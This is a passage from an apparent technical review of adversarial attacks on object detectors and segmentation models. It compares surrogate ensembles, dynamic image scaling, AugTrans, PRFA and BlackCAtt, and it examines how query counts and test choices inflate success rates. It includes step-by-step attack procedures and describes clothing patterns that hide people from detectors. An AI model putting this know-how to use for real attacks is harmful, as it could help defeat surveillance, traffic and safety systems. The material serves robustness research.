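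Zhu and colleagues, like Cai, Tan and Asif, give less weight to surrogates with larger losses, but they update the weights throughout the optimisation. The changing weights lowered mAP by only 0.1 to 0.4 points. Perhaps the surrogates' losses were already similar in size, since the method scores every detector by object confidence and classification loss instead of its full training loss. Adding SSD as a third surrogate lowered the average mAP only from 28.3 to 27.7, and it slightly weakened the attack on Faster R-CNN.

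Other recent work deals with gradients that point in different directions, which balanced losses don't prevent. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks*, designed car camouflage in a driving simulator. They measured the similarity of two detectors by the cosine of the angle between their gradients:

$$S(a,b) = \frac{\langle g_a, g_b\rangle}{\|g_a\|\,\|g_b\|}$$

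A value near 1 means that attacking either detector requires nearly the same change to the camouflage, and a negative value means that the required changes conflict. The researchers started with the least similar pair of detectors and repeatedly added the one that differed most from those already chosen. To reduce conflicts, they also split the camouflage into small squares and rescaled the gradients in each one so that no detector's gradients dominated.

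With four surrogates, the camouflage pushed the confidence of unseen convolutional detectors below 50% in 82% of cases, and that of unseen transformer-based detectors in 80%. Going from two surrogates to four helped, but a fifth added little because the others already covered most of its gradient directions. Faster R-CNN and Cascade R-CNN, which are very similar, worked much less well together than detectors with different designs. These results support choosing surrogates for variety rather than number. However, the success rates on unseen detectors may be somewhat inflated, because choosing the most unusual detectors as surrogates leaves the more typical ones as victims. The success rate on the surrogates was indeed lower, at 77%.

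Mixed ensembles also work against fairly recent detectors. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* (2026) describes a clothing pattern computed on Deformable DETR, YOLOv9 and Faster R-CNN. In digital tests, the pattern succeeded 70% to 81% of the time on nine other detectors, including 76% on YOLOv11 and 70% on DINO. The attacker can change the clothing as much as they like, so these rates are weak evidence of how often faint perturbations, or attacks that aim for a false label chosen in advance, would succeed.

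Larger ensembles need not be much slower. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want*, keep a pool of 20 models but use only four in each iteration, changing the selection during the attack. They report 8.5% better transfer than existing attacks with the same amount of computation. Their method is general, and an attacker who used it with detectors would probably have to rebalance the weights whenever the selection changed.

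## Transfer attacks that vary the image scale

Using an ensemble makes the perturbation less dependent on any one surrogate. An attacker with a single surrogate can instead vary the image size while computing the perturbation. Most of the evidence for this approach comes from segmentation models and image classifiers, with less from detectors.

### Why the scale matters

Objects appear at many sizes in photographs, so detectors and segmentation models analyse features at several levels of detail. Most first resize the image, which changes how their convolutional filters respond to a pattern, because each filter covers a fixed number of pixels.

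Resizing can also erase a perturbation. Suppose the attacker changes four neighbouring pixel values by +8, −8, +8 and −8. Halving the image's width by averaging pairs of pixels then cancels the changes. Changes of +8, +8, −8 and −8 become +8 and −8, so the coarser pattern survives.

Arnab, Miksik and Torr (2017), in *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks*, measured this effect on DeepLab v2, which processes each image at 50%, 75% and 100% of its full size using the same weights. The usual score for a segmentation model is mean intersection over union (mIoU), which applies the overlap measure for boxes to pixels:

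$$\mathrm{mIoU} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{c=1}^{K}\frac{|P_c \cap T_c|}{|P_c \cup T_c|}$$

Here $K$ is the number of classes, $P_c$ is the set of pixels that the model assigns to class $c$, and $T_c$ is the set whose true class is $c$. Suppose 1,000 pixels show road and the model labels 900 pixels as road, 800 of them correctly. The IoU for road is then 800/1,100, or 0.73. An untargeted attacker tries to minimize the mIoU.

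The table shows how much of its clean score DeepLab v2 kept, in per cent, under an iterative attack with ε = 8.

| Scale at test time | Attack computed at 50% | At 75% | At 100% | At all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 18.0 | 92.0 | 96.9 | 20.0 |
| 75% | 99.5 | 17.9 | 89.9 | 20.4 |
| 100% | 100.0 | 79.0 | 15.5 | 16.8 |

A perturbation made for the half-size image did no measurable harm at full size, even with the same model weights. Attacking all three scales at once worked at every scale but helped much less against other models. An FCN model (an older segmentation design) with a VGG backbone kept 78.5% of its score under the multi-scale attack and 84.9% under the full-size one. Scale differences therefore greatly limited transfer within one model but explained only a small part of the poor transfer between models, at least for a ten-step attack.

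Chow and colleagues ran a similar test on detectors. They computed untargeted TOG perturbations for Faster R-CNN on VOC images of 600 by 600 pixels, then resized the perturbed images. The table shows mAP.

| Image size | 300 | 400 | 500 | 600 | 700 | 800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 65.33 | 67.85 | 68.00 | 67.37 | 67.91 | 67.76 |
| Perturbed images | 50.15 | 29.50 | 15.07 | 2.64 | 6.84 | 3.86 |

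Shrinking the image weakened the attack much more than enlarging it, which the researchers attribute to the loss of fine detail. YOLOv3 showed the same pattern over a narrower range. An attack at 416 pixels reduced mAP to 0.56 at that size, 25.26 at 352 pixels and 12.16 at 480.

These figures probably overstate how effective the attacks are, because Chow and colleagues chose a resizing method that preserved the perturbation better. They used nearest-neighbour interpolation, which copies pixel values instead of averaging them. The type of attack also matters. At 500 pixels, DAG and RAP, which change the image much less overall, left Faster R-CNN with a mAP of 46.58 and 56.96 respectively.

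### Resizing as a defence

A defender could exploit this by resizing incoming images. With images at half size, Faster R-CNN lost only 2 points of mAP on clean images and recovered most of its accuracy under attack.

This defence is weak against an attacker who plans for it. Arnab and colleagues demonstrated this with four other random transformations: JPEG compression, blurring, colour shifts and conversion to greyscale. Each made DeepLab v2 substantially more resistant to an ordinary attack. The researchers then averaged the gradient over ten randomly transformed copies of the image at each step, a technique called expectation over transformation. Against this attack, compression and blurring helped only marginally, and the two colour changes didn't help at all. Arnab and colleagues argue that attacks at several scales should defeat random resizing in the same way, and cite other researchers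 who confirmed it.

### Dynamic scaling

Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples on Segmentation Models Can be Easy to Transfer*, turned random resizing into a transfer attack called dynamic scaling. It is untargeted and uses one surrogate. The attacker starts with an image and its mask, which gives the correct label of every pixel, and repeats these steps:

1. Draw a scaling ratio at random between 0.5 and 1.5.
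2. Resize both the current perturbed image and the mask by that ratio.
3. Run the surrogate on the resized image and compute its average loss over all pixels, using the resized mask.
4. Backpropagate through the resizing operation to get a gradient for the image at its original size.
5. Take a signed-gradient step that raises the loss, within a budget of about 8.

The attack runs for 1,000 steps. In symbols, the loss at each step is

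$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{i=1}^{HW}\mathrm{CE}\big(f(\psi(x+\delta))_i,\ \psi(y)_i\big)$$

where $\psi$ is the resizing operation, $y$ is the mask, CE is the cross-entropy loss, and $H$ and $W$ are the image's height and width. Similar attacks on classifiers resize only the image, since the label for the whole image stays the same. A segmentation model's correct output changes size with the image, so the attacker has to resize the mask too.

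The table shows the mIoU that remained on VOC images when the victims were built on a ResNet-50 or ResNet-101 backbone.

| Surrogate | Victim | Clean images | Fixed scale | Dynamic scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCN, VGG-16 | PSPNet, ResNet-50 | 78.55 | 29.79 | 12.21 |
| FCN, VGG-16 | PSPNet, ResNet-101 | 79.11 | 40.32 | 20.38 |
| FCN, VGG-16 | DeepLabV3, ResNet-50 | 78.17 | 31.95 | 9.69 |
| FCN, VGG-16 | DeepLabV3, ResNet-101 | 80.55 | 41.19 | 23.70 |
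| DeepLabV3, ResNet-50 | PSPNet, ResNet-101 | 79.11 | 22.01 | 12.32 |
| DeepLabV3, ResNet-50 | DeepLabV3, ResNet-101 | 80.55 | 22.58 | 13.64 |

Perturbations made with dynamic scaling also transferred between image sizes on the same model. When FCN processed the image at half size, its mIoU was 50.74 under a fixed-scale perturbation and 10.40 under one made with dynamic scaling. Varying the size by only 10% helped considerably, and ranges wider than 50% added little.

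Adversarial training, in which engineers add perturbed images to the training data, was a much better defence than changing the scale. Victim models trained this way had an mIoU of 58 to 67 under dynamic scaling, compared with 71 to 73 on clean images. Their scores under dynamic scaling were less than 2 points lower than under the fixed-scale attack.

### Is overfitting the obstacle?

Gu and colleagues argue that multi-scale recognition, rather than overfitting to the surrogate, limits transfer between segmentation models. Between classifiers, more attack steps first improved transfer and then made it worse, which is the usual sign of overfitting. When the surrogate was FCN with a VGG backbone, transfer did not decline even after 10,000 steps, but the perturbations still transferred only partly. The researchers conclude that something else must limit transfer, and they point to the pooling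 layers and dilated (spread-out) filters that segmentation models use to handle objects of different sizes.

The argument is sound for that surrogate but doesn't cover the others. Perturbations for surrogates with ResNet backbones began to overfit after about five steps. Dynamic scaling prevented this, so part of its benefit there may come from reducing overfitting. The test also can't detect a perturbation that depends on features specific to its surrogate but doesn't transfer worse as the attack continues.

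The first four rows of the table are therefore the best evidence for the role of scale. The surrogate showed no decline, both attacks ran for 1,000 steps, and dynamic scaling still reduced the remaining mIoU by 42% to 70%. But Gu and colleagues compared dynamic scaling only with a fixed-scale attack. Slight random rotations might have helped too, in which case variety in the images would matter more than scale itself.

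### Averaging gradients over several copies

Dynamic scaling uses one random size per step. The attacker can instead compute gradients for several versions of the image at each step and average them. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability through Block Stretch and Shrink* (2025) states that such methods aim to make the perturbation less dependent on a single input pattern or surrogate.

Guo, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability Against Defenses via Multi-Scale Transformation*, use seven versions of the image, the original and six reduced copies. They make three copies by blurring the image slightly and dropping every other row, every other column, or both. They make the other three by repeating the process on the copy that lost both. They enlarge each copy to the original size before running the surrogate. The objects therefore keep their original dimensions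 and only lose detail, so the method is closer to blurring than to dynamic scaling, which changes object size.

In untargeted tests with ε = 16 and Inception-v3 as the surrogate, this attack fooled seven defended classifiers 32.8% of the time on average. An attack with random resizing and padding fooled them 13.0% of the time, but it used one gradient per step instead of seven. Guo, Wan and colleagues did not test detectors.

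Plans with helper objects aim for a chosen label, so targeted attacks are more relevant to them. Peng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Transferability of Targeted Adversarial Examples*, found that plain image scaling raised the average targeted success rate on 14 unseen classifiers from 0.8% to 54.7%, with ε = 16 and ResNet-50 as the surrogate. It added only about a tenth to the computing time. (The well-known "scale-invariant" attack, despite its name, changes pixel brightness rather than image size.)

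Peng and colleagues also tested scaling with an ensemble. Their full method combines scaling with other transformations. The table shows average targeted success rates in per cent.

| Attack | Convolutional victims | Transformer victims |
|---|---|---|
| One surrogate, no transformation | 1.3 | 0.3 |
| Four surrogates, no transformation | 23.0 | 9.7 |
| One surrogate, full method | 89.2 | 70.3 |
| Four surrogates, full method | 98.1 | 91.2 |

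Transforming the image helped much more than adding surrogates, and doing both worked best. Peng and colleagues suggest that a classifier responds to different objects at different scales, so the perturbation has to override the evidence for all of them. If so, scaling partly resembles a plan that relabels every object in the scene.

Resizing doesn't always help, though. Jiang and Chen (2026), in *The Scissors Effect*, tested random resizing and padding in untargeted attacks on ImageNet classifiers. These changes raised the average success rate from 44.0% to 58.6% with an ordinary surrogate but lowered it from 76.0% to 65.7% with an adversarially trained one. They suggest that resizing distorts the gradient in both cases but removes noise only when the gradient has a lot of it. A researcher who uses random resizing with an adversarially trained surrogate could therefore overestimate how well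 a defence works. Nobody appears to have checked whether this also happens with detectors.

### AugTrans

Pandey, Mi and colleagues (2026), in *AugTrans*, adapted these transformations to detectors. Their untargeted attack averages the gradient over ten copies of the image at each of 160 steps. It applies two random transformations to each copy, chosen from these types:

- It rotates the image by up to 8 degrees at first and 12 by the end, around the image's centre, a random point or the centre of an object.
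- It resizes the image by an amount that depends on the objects in it, then crops or pads the result to the original size.
- It adds random noise.

For the resizing, Pandey and colleagues take the average height of the three largest objects as a fraction $r$ of the image's height. The vertical scaling factor is

$$s = (1 + r\rho)(1 + \zeta)$$

where ρ is a random number between 0.2 and 0.5 and ζ is one between −0.1 and 0.1. They calculate the horizontal factor from the widths in the same way. If the objects average 40% of the image's height, $s$ lies between 0.97 and 1.32. If they average 5%, it lies between 0.91 and 1.13, and almost all of the variation comes from ζ. The method never shrinks an image by more than 10%, although Chow and colleagues found that shrinking does the most damage to a perturbation. Dynamic scaling covers a much wider range.

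With Faster R-CNN as the surrogate and a budget of only 5, AugTrans lowered YOLOv5s's mAP on COCO images from 32.6 to 2.06, while the best earlier method tested lowered it to 8.6. AugTrans also lowered DETR's mAP from 42.5 to 2.8 and DINO's to 5.4. The attack did not need human annotations, since boxes predicted by the surrogate worked about as well. JPEG compression was the best defence tested, but it reduced the average number of detections on perturbed COCO images only from 89.3 to 84.9.

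The results on DETR are surprisingly strong, because most of the earlier transfer attacks that Jayasundara and colleagues compiled left its mAP at 12.7 or higher, despite budgets of about 16. Pandey and colleagues ran each experiment once, so a replication would be valuable.

It is unclear how much the resizing contributed. In one analysis, the attack without the new transformations left YOLOv5s at 13.2 mAP. Adding rotation lowered this to 10.8, and then adding resizing lowered it to 7.5. In another analysis, resizing alone lowered the score only from 32.6 to 29.5, which would make it far weaker than the basic attack in the first analysis. The researchers also state that the full method's gain of 5.34 points exceeds the sum of the separate gains, but they give that sum as 6.2.

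### Dynamic scaling against an ensemble

Cai, Tan and Asif compared their ensemble with dynamic scaling in untargeted attacks on segmentation models, using a budget of 8. Their main ensemble had six surrogates with ResNet-50 backbones, and they could adjust its weights with up to 20 queries. On victims with the same backbone, both approaches reduced mIoU to nearly zero, with at most 2.56 remaining after dynamic scaling and at most 1.69 after the ensemble attack with queries.

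The only surrogate is DeepLabV3 with a ResNet-50 backbone. The table shows the mIoU remaining after each attack, so lower figures mean stronger attacks. The differences are larger on victims with ResNet-101 backbones.

| Attack | Queries | Cityscapes, PSPNet | Cityscapes, DeepLabV3 | VOC, PSPNet | VOC, DeepLabV3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One surrogate, fixed scale | 0 | 21.72 | 22.23 | 22.01 | 22.58 |
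| One surrogate, dynamic scaling | 0 | 7.97 | 7.11 | 12.32 | 13.64 |
| Six ResNet-50 surrogates | 0 | 4.91 | 4.84 | 24.28 | 24.63 |
| Six ResNet-50 surrogates | 20 | 1.55 | 1.09 | 18.07 | 17.61 |
| Six ResNet-101 surrogates | 0 | not reported | not reported | 12.49 | 12.35 |
| Six ResNet-101 surrogates | 20 | not reported | not reported | 4.04 | 3.32 |

On Cityscapes, a set of street scenes, the ensemble with queries did far better than dynamic scaling. On VOC, dynamic scaling with one surrogate and no queries beat the ResNet-50 ensemble, even when the ensemble made 20 queries. The ensemble beat dynamic scaling there only when its six surrogates had the same backbone as the victims, which an attacker may not know. Without queries, those six surrogates only matched dynamic scaling.

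DeepLabV3 was also a good choice of surrogate. Even at a fixed scale, its attack on VOC was slightly stronger than the ResNet-50 ensemble without queries. With PSPNet as the surrogate, dynamic scaling left scores of 16.10 and 18.57 on the two VOC victims, about the same as the ResNet-50 ensemble with 20 queries.

Cai, Tan and Asif apparently did not rerun dynamic scaling, since their figures for it match Gu and colleagues' to the second decimal place. The two groups attacked different models with the same designs. On clean Cityscapes images, Gu and colleagues' models scored 63 to 65 and Cai, Tan and Asif's scored 77 to 79. Dynamic scaling left its victims with about 12% of their clean scores, and the ensemble with queries left its victims with about 2%, so the ensemble's lead on Cityscapes is probably real. On VOC, the two groups' clean scores differ by at most 2 points.

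### Varying the scale of a context-based plan

This comparison does not show whether varying the scale works better than planning around context. Cai, Tan and Asif tested context-based plans only on detectors and dynamic scaling only on segmentation models. Pandey and colleagues attacked detectors but did not include context-based plans in their comparison.

A fair test would give both attacks the same goal, since lowering mAP is much easier than producing a chosen label on a chosen object. Both should also use the same surrogates, perturbation budget, number of queries and amount of computation. At present, AugTrans computes 1,600 gradients per image, while the zero-query attack of Cai, Rane and colleagues computes at most 50. The victims should process images at several sizes, and the researchers should report success both with and without a context check. Varying the scale doesn't make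 a false label fit its surroundings, so it may do little to get an attack past such a check.

The two methods are not really rivals. Like an ensemble, scaling leaves the planned output $y^*$ alone and changes only how the attacker pursues it. An attacker could minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{s}\big[\mathcal{L}\big(f(\psi_s(x+\delta)),\ \psi_s(y^*)\big)\big], \qquad 0.5 \le s \le 1.5$$

where $\psi_s$ resizes the image by the ratio $s$ and multiplies the coordinates of every box in the plan by the same number. At half size, a helper object's box with corners at (100, 50) and (180, 210) would have corners at (50, 25) and (90, 105). Its label would stay the same, and so would its distance from the victim object as a fraction of the image's diagonal. The plan therefore fits the scene equally well at every size. Cropping, as in AugTrans, would need more care because it could cut a helper out of the image.

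The combination might help most where the surrogate is already easy to fool. In the zero-query tests with the largest budget, attack plans usually worked on the surrogate but often failed on the victims, and scaling is meant to reduce that gap.

Varying the scale could also make the attack harder to optimize, because one perturbation would have to produce several false labels at many sizes within the same budget. This would probably take more steps and might fail more often on the surrogate. Small helper objects would be the hardest to keep, since one that is 20 pixels wide shrinks to 10 at half size, and the detector may then miss it.

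## Queries and success rates: what the numbers can show

The attacks compared so far compute their perturbations on surrogate detectors and query the victim at most ten times. Other black-box attacks search for a perturbation by trial and error, which can take thousands of queries. More tries raise an attack's success rate even if the method is no better, so a success rate means little unless the number of tries is also reported.

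### Searching by trial and error

Liang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Parallel Rectangle Flip Attack*, describe an attack (PRFA) that uses only the victim detector's final boxes and their confidence scores. Its goal is any detection error, not a chosen label. The search works as follows:

1. Find the parts of the image most likely to contain objects, using the victim's own boxes or the output of another detector.
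2. Choose several random rectangles there and change their pixel values, flipping the sign of the changes horizontally or vertically so that neighbouring parts differ.
3. Submit the image and compute a loss from the confidence of the reported boxes and their overlap with the real objects.
4. Keep the changes if the loss falls, and discard them otherwise.
5. Repeat, with fewer rectangles per query as the search goes on.

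The rectangles address a problem that classifiers don't have. If an attacker suppresses only the reported box, non-maximum suppression no longer deletes the weaker boxes around it, and one of them may be reported instead. Changing several rectangles at once also reduces the number of queries needed. In the researchers' analysis, a bound on the search error shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{QP}$ after $Q$ queries with $P$ rectangles each, so using four rectangles per query tightens the bound about as much as making four times as many queries. The analysis assumes that the detector's output changes smoothly with the pixels, which is doubtful because boxes can disappear from the output suddenly.

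*A Large-scale Multiple-objective Method for Black-box Attack against Object Detection* (2022) replaces the random search with GARSDC, a genetic algorithm designed to remove correct detections and add false ones at the same time. On average, it lowered mAP by 12.0 points more than PRFA did. The paper also reports that it reduced queries by "nearly 1000 times". This presumably means nearly 1,000 fewer queries, since a thousandth of PRFA's usual number would be only a handful.

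Nguyen and colleagues limited their tests to ten queries. They consider the 5,000 to 100,000 allowed in some studies impractical, because a defence could easily notice the repetition. The objection is fair for an online service that logs its users' images, but not when an attacker buys the same camera and queries it in private.

### BlackCAtt

In December 2025, Navaratnarajah and colleagues introduced BlackCAtt, an attack based on their minimal sets of pixels that are enough on their own to trigger a detection. The attacker hides parts of the image in turn and ranks the pixels by how much the detection depends on them. The attacker then extracts a minimal set from this ranking and adds noise only to those pixels. If the attack works, the attacker tries weaker noise or fewer pixels.

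The basic versions need only labels and boxes. In tests on YOLOv11 with a tight limit on visible change, the most successful version removed the detection in 32.7% of images, changed its label in 21.8% and added a false detection in 53.3%. For noise placed around the edge of the object's box, the rates were 10.0%, 4.4% and 23.1%.

Another version also uses confidence scores. The table compares it with Sparse-RS, an existing random search, when both could change only 0.5% of the image. Each cell gives the success rate and the average number of queries.

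| Attack | Remove a detection | Change its label | Add a detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse-RS | 76.9% (432) | 5.6% (930) | 88.2% (104) |
| BlackCAtt | 58.2% (133) | 4.6% (204) | 65.3% (56) |

These counts leave out the roughly 2,125 detector calls BlackCAtt makes to find its pixel set, so it appears to need far fewer queries than Sparse-RS. Even if an attacker reuses the set for all three goals, the total is about 2,500 queries per image for BlackCAtt and 1,500 for Sparse-RS. BlackCAtt's advantage is that its changes are harder to see and easier to explain.

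Label changes were rare for every method, even though any wrong label counted. When the limit was instead on the overall size of the perturbation, PRFA averaged 3,395 queries and changed the label in 0.2% of images. Evidently, even thousands of queries do not make up for the lack of a gradient when an attack must change the label with a small perturbation.

The main tests used only images with a single detection. In a smaller test on 200 images with several detections, the best removal rates were 5% with the limit on overall size and 16% with the limit on the number of pixels. These rates are much lower than those in the main tests, although Navaratnarajah and colleagues describe the results as similar.

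The next table shows how much the attacks differ in feedback and goal.

| Attack | What the attacker sees | Queries per image | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRFA | boxes and scores | up to thousands | any error |
| BlackCAtt | boxes and labels, sometimes scores | over 2,000 | remove, relabel or add a detection |
| Ensemble with adjusted weights | a measure of the victim's loss | 5 to 10 | chosen label |
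| Helper objects added one at a time | boxes and labels | up to 6 | chosen label |
| Plans chosen in advance | nothing | 0 | chosen label |

### What repeated attempts do to a success rate

Suppose one attempt succeeds 14.8% of the time. If further attempts were independent and equally likely to work, the chance of at least one success in six would be

$$1-(1-0.148)^6 = 0.617$$

Against RetinaNet with ε = 10, the few-query attack of Cai, Rane and colleagues started with a consistent success rate of 14.8% and reached only 35.8% after six attempts. An attack counts as successful here only if the detected labels also pass the pairwise check.

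| Attempts allowed | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported success rate (%) | 14.8 | 21.6 | 27.0 | 31.4 | 34.2 | 35.8 |
| Rate if attempts were independent (%) | 14.8 | 27.4 | 38.2 | 47.3 | 55.1 | 61.7 |
| New successes, out of 500 images | 74 | 34 | 27 | 22 | 14 | 8 |

The attempts are correlated because some images are much easier to attack than others. Attacks on the easy images succeed early, so the later attempts are on the harder ones. A simple model fits the reported rates to within about 2.5 points. It assumes that only 38% of the images can be attacked successfully, and that each attempt on one of these has a 39% chance of success. Other models might fit as well, especially since each new attempt adds a helper object instead of repeating the last one. But the flattening curve suggests that a seventh or eighth attempt would have gained very little.

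Repeated attempts still more than doubled the success rate, so an attack with six tries needs a baseline with six tries. The original comparison between helper objects and the victim-only attack had no such baseline. A fair one would vary something unrelated to context on each try, such as the starting perturbation or the weights of the surrogates. Rerunning the same victim-only attack would produce essentially the same image each time, because in the 2022 implementation the perturbation starts at zero and follows the surrogate's gradient with no random step. The random-helper attack comes closest to a fair baseline, since it had the same number of attempts as the context-based attack.

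Whether a zero-query attack is better than a few-query one depends on the consequences of a failed attempt. The two versions of the zero-query attack reached 21.0% and 23.2% on RetinaNet in the same test. The few-query attack exceeds both rates by its third attempt if earlier failures go unnoticed. If each failed attempt instead had a 50% chance of raising an alarm that ends the attack, the few-query attack would succeed only 20.3% of the time. With these figures, the better zero-query version succeeds more often than the few-query attack whenever the chance of an alarm is above about 36%.

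### Differences too small to trust

A success rate from 500 images is an estimate. For a rate $p$ measured on $n$ images, the 95% margin of error is approximately

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For a 30% success rate measured on 500 images, the margin of error is 4.0 percentage points either way. The difference between two such rates has a margin of about 5.7 points if they come from separate sets of images. For the main comparisons on individual victim detectors, the table shows whether the difference between each pair of rates exceeds its exact margin.

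| Comparison | Range of differences | Average | Differences beyond the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helper objects over victim-only attack | 4.6 to 20.8 | 12.8 | 36 of 36 |
| Adjusted ensemble over helper objects, VOC only | 8.8 to 38.6 | 24.1 | 15 of 15 |
| Context-based over random helpers | −1.6 to 8.8 | 3.8 | 7 of 36 |
| Success probability matrix over random suitable labels | 0.2 to 9.4 | 2.6 | 1 of 30 |

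The large differences come from comparisons with unequal numbers of attempts or different implementations. The comparisons that isolate the choice of labels are fairer, but their differences are mostly within the margin.

The test is too strict when both attacks are run on the same images, because then only the images where their outcomes differ matter. Suppose one attack succeeds on 150 of 500 images and another on 170. If the second succeeds everywhere the first does and on 20 more images, its lead is very unlikely to be due to chance. If it succeeds on 70 images where the first fails but fails on 50 where the first succeeds, its lead could easily be due to chance. Distinguishing these cases requires the result for each image, and the published tables give only totals.

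The differences are small, but almost all are in the same direction. Another limitation is the small number of victim detectors, which testing on more images would not fix. An average over three to six models from one software library, all trained on the same photographs, may not predict the result on another detector.

### How the test cases move the results

Success rates can depend more on the choice of photographs and classes than on the choice of attack. With ε = 10, the attack of Cai, Xie and colleagues succeeded against RetinaNet on 22.6% of VOC images but only 12.0% of COCO images. That 10.6-point gap is larger than the gain from helper objects, which was 8.8 points on VOC and 4.6 on COCO.

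Success rates also depend on how target labels are chosen. Labels drawn at random from the absent classes include many hard cases, such as turning a bird into a table. Tests of GLOW found higher success rates for related targets, which suggests that an attacker who only needs some plausible error could choose an easier label. Random selection therefore probably understates what such an attacker could do, but it is a fair test of an attacker who needs a particular label.

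Cai, Tan and Asif chose each victim object from the victim detector's own output. This excludes objects that the detector already misses, but different detectors may be tested on different objects. It also assumes some knowledge that a zero-query attacker would not have.

A targeted attack must produce a false label in roughly the right place, so a stricter IoU threshold makes it harder. The shared test uses a threshold of 0.3, and its success rates would be lower at 0.5, though nobody has reported by how much. A stricter threshold makes it easier to hide an object, because that attack succeeds when no sufficiently accurate box remains.

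The table gives an example from *AdvSerial* (July 2026), the study of patterns that hide pedestrians. It shows how often, in per cent, the YOLOv2 detector failed to find the person.

| Pattern on the clothing | IoU 0.3 | IoU 0.5 | IoU 0.7 | IoU 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain white | 14.3 | 17.0 | 42.3 | 98.9 |
| AdvSerial | 89.7 | 89.7 | 91.8 | 99.4 |

At a threshold of 0.9, a blank white patch appears to be a nearly perfect attack because YOLOv2 rarely draws a box that accurate. Scene conditions can also inflate an attack's success rate. In simulated scenes without any attack, the detector missed 5.6% of people on a sunny day and 30.6% on a clear night. A hiding attack's success rate is therefore informative only when compared with the detector's failure rate without the attack.

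Nguyen and colleagues left success rates out of their evaluation because each study defines success differently. They measured the percentage fall in mAP, a more uniform metric that suits targeted attacks poorly. For instance, the ensemble attack lowered Faster R-CNN's mAP by 23.6% with one query and 22.6% with ten. The researchers explain that further optimisation made the perturbation smaller and did not aim to lower mAP.

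### Newer detectors

The published tests of context-based attack plans appear to include no victim detector newer than Deformable DETR, from 2021. The best evidence on how such perturbations transfer to later models comes from Nguyen and colleagues, who perturbed all 5,000 COCO validation images using the ensemble attack with ε = 10 and tested them on 26 detectors that the attack had not used.

Newer models lost less mAP than older ones. RTMDet (2022), GLIP and Grounding DINO each lost less than 10% of theirs, even when GLIP was one of the surrogates. Attacks using four varied surrogates did more damage to these models than attacks using YOLOv3 and GLIP as the surrogates. mAP fell most for small objects, particularly with older detectors, where the drop was 10 to 20 percentage points greater than for larger objects.

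These results probably understate the risk to newer detectors. The attacker adjusted the perturbations using feedback from RetinaNet, so an attacker who could query Grounding DINO might do better against it. A small fall in mAP could also hide some successful changes to individual labels. A strong untargeted attack such as AugTrans can do much more damage, even to a fairly recent detector like DINO.

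Resistance to transferred attacks is also weak evidence of resistance to an attacker with full access. Nguyen and colleagues found that, of seven detectors, a small version of YOLOv3 had the largest fall in mAP (43.4%) when they attacked it directly and the smallest average fall (4.4%) when they used the other six as surrogates. Its features may have little in common with those of the others.

In other recent tests, newer models were also harder to fool in some ways. When Navaratnarajah and colleagues attacked RT-DETR (2023), almost every method changed the label in under 3% of images, though most added a false detection in over 80%. In *AdvSerial*, YOLOv8 still found 63.8% of the people when attacked with a pattern computed on YOLOv2, and YOLOv12 (2025) found 92.4%. Treating a low transfer rate from a 2017 surrogate as protection would still be unwise, since attackers can download newer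 surrogates too.

### From image files to the physical world

To change every pixel of a digital image, an attacker needs access to the image itself. Someone who uploads a photograph to an online service has that access, and so does an intruder who can alter a camera's output before it reaches the detector, but a person standing in front of the camera does not. The intruder could also replace the whole image, so a faint perturbation is mainly useful when people might look at the picture too.

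Speed is also an obstacle with live video. On an older graphics card, the context-aware attack took Nguyen and colleagues 4.2 seconds per image with one query and 28.6 seconds with ten. They cite a minimum of ten frames per second for traffic monitoring. Faster hardware would help, but the attacker would still have to compute a new perturbation for each frame or find one that works across many.

Physical attacks instead use a printed, visible pattern, which can change colours far more than ε = 10 allows but must still work when distance, angle and lighting change. *AdvSerial* tested printed clothing on people filmed from 3 metres up indoors and 5 metres up outdoors. YOLOv5 found people in ordinary clothes every time. When they wore a pattern computed for YOLOv5, it found them 8.7% of the time when they stood still and 35.6% when they walked. Patterns computed for two older YOLO models almost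 never worked from some angles behind the person.

Those results are for the detector the attackers had full access to. Transfer from YOLO models to Faster R-CNN was much weaker in the study's transfer tests (the 4% to 30% mentioned earlier), but another table gives 79.2% for a YOLOv2 pattern, and the researchers don't explain the conflict. It is also unclear whether the transfer tests used printed clothing or computer renderings. Until someone resolves this, the low figures justify caution about physical transfer but don't reliably estimate it.

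All of these patterns hide a person, which is easier than producing a chosen label. To carry out a context-based plan physically, an attacker would need to put a pattern on the victim object and on each helper object, keep them all in view of the camera, and make an unseen detector report a different chosen label for each. None of the studies of context-based plans tried this.
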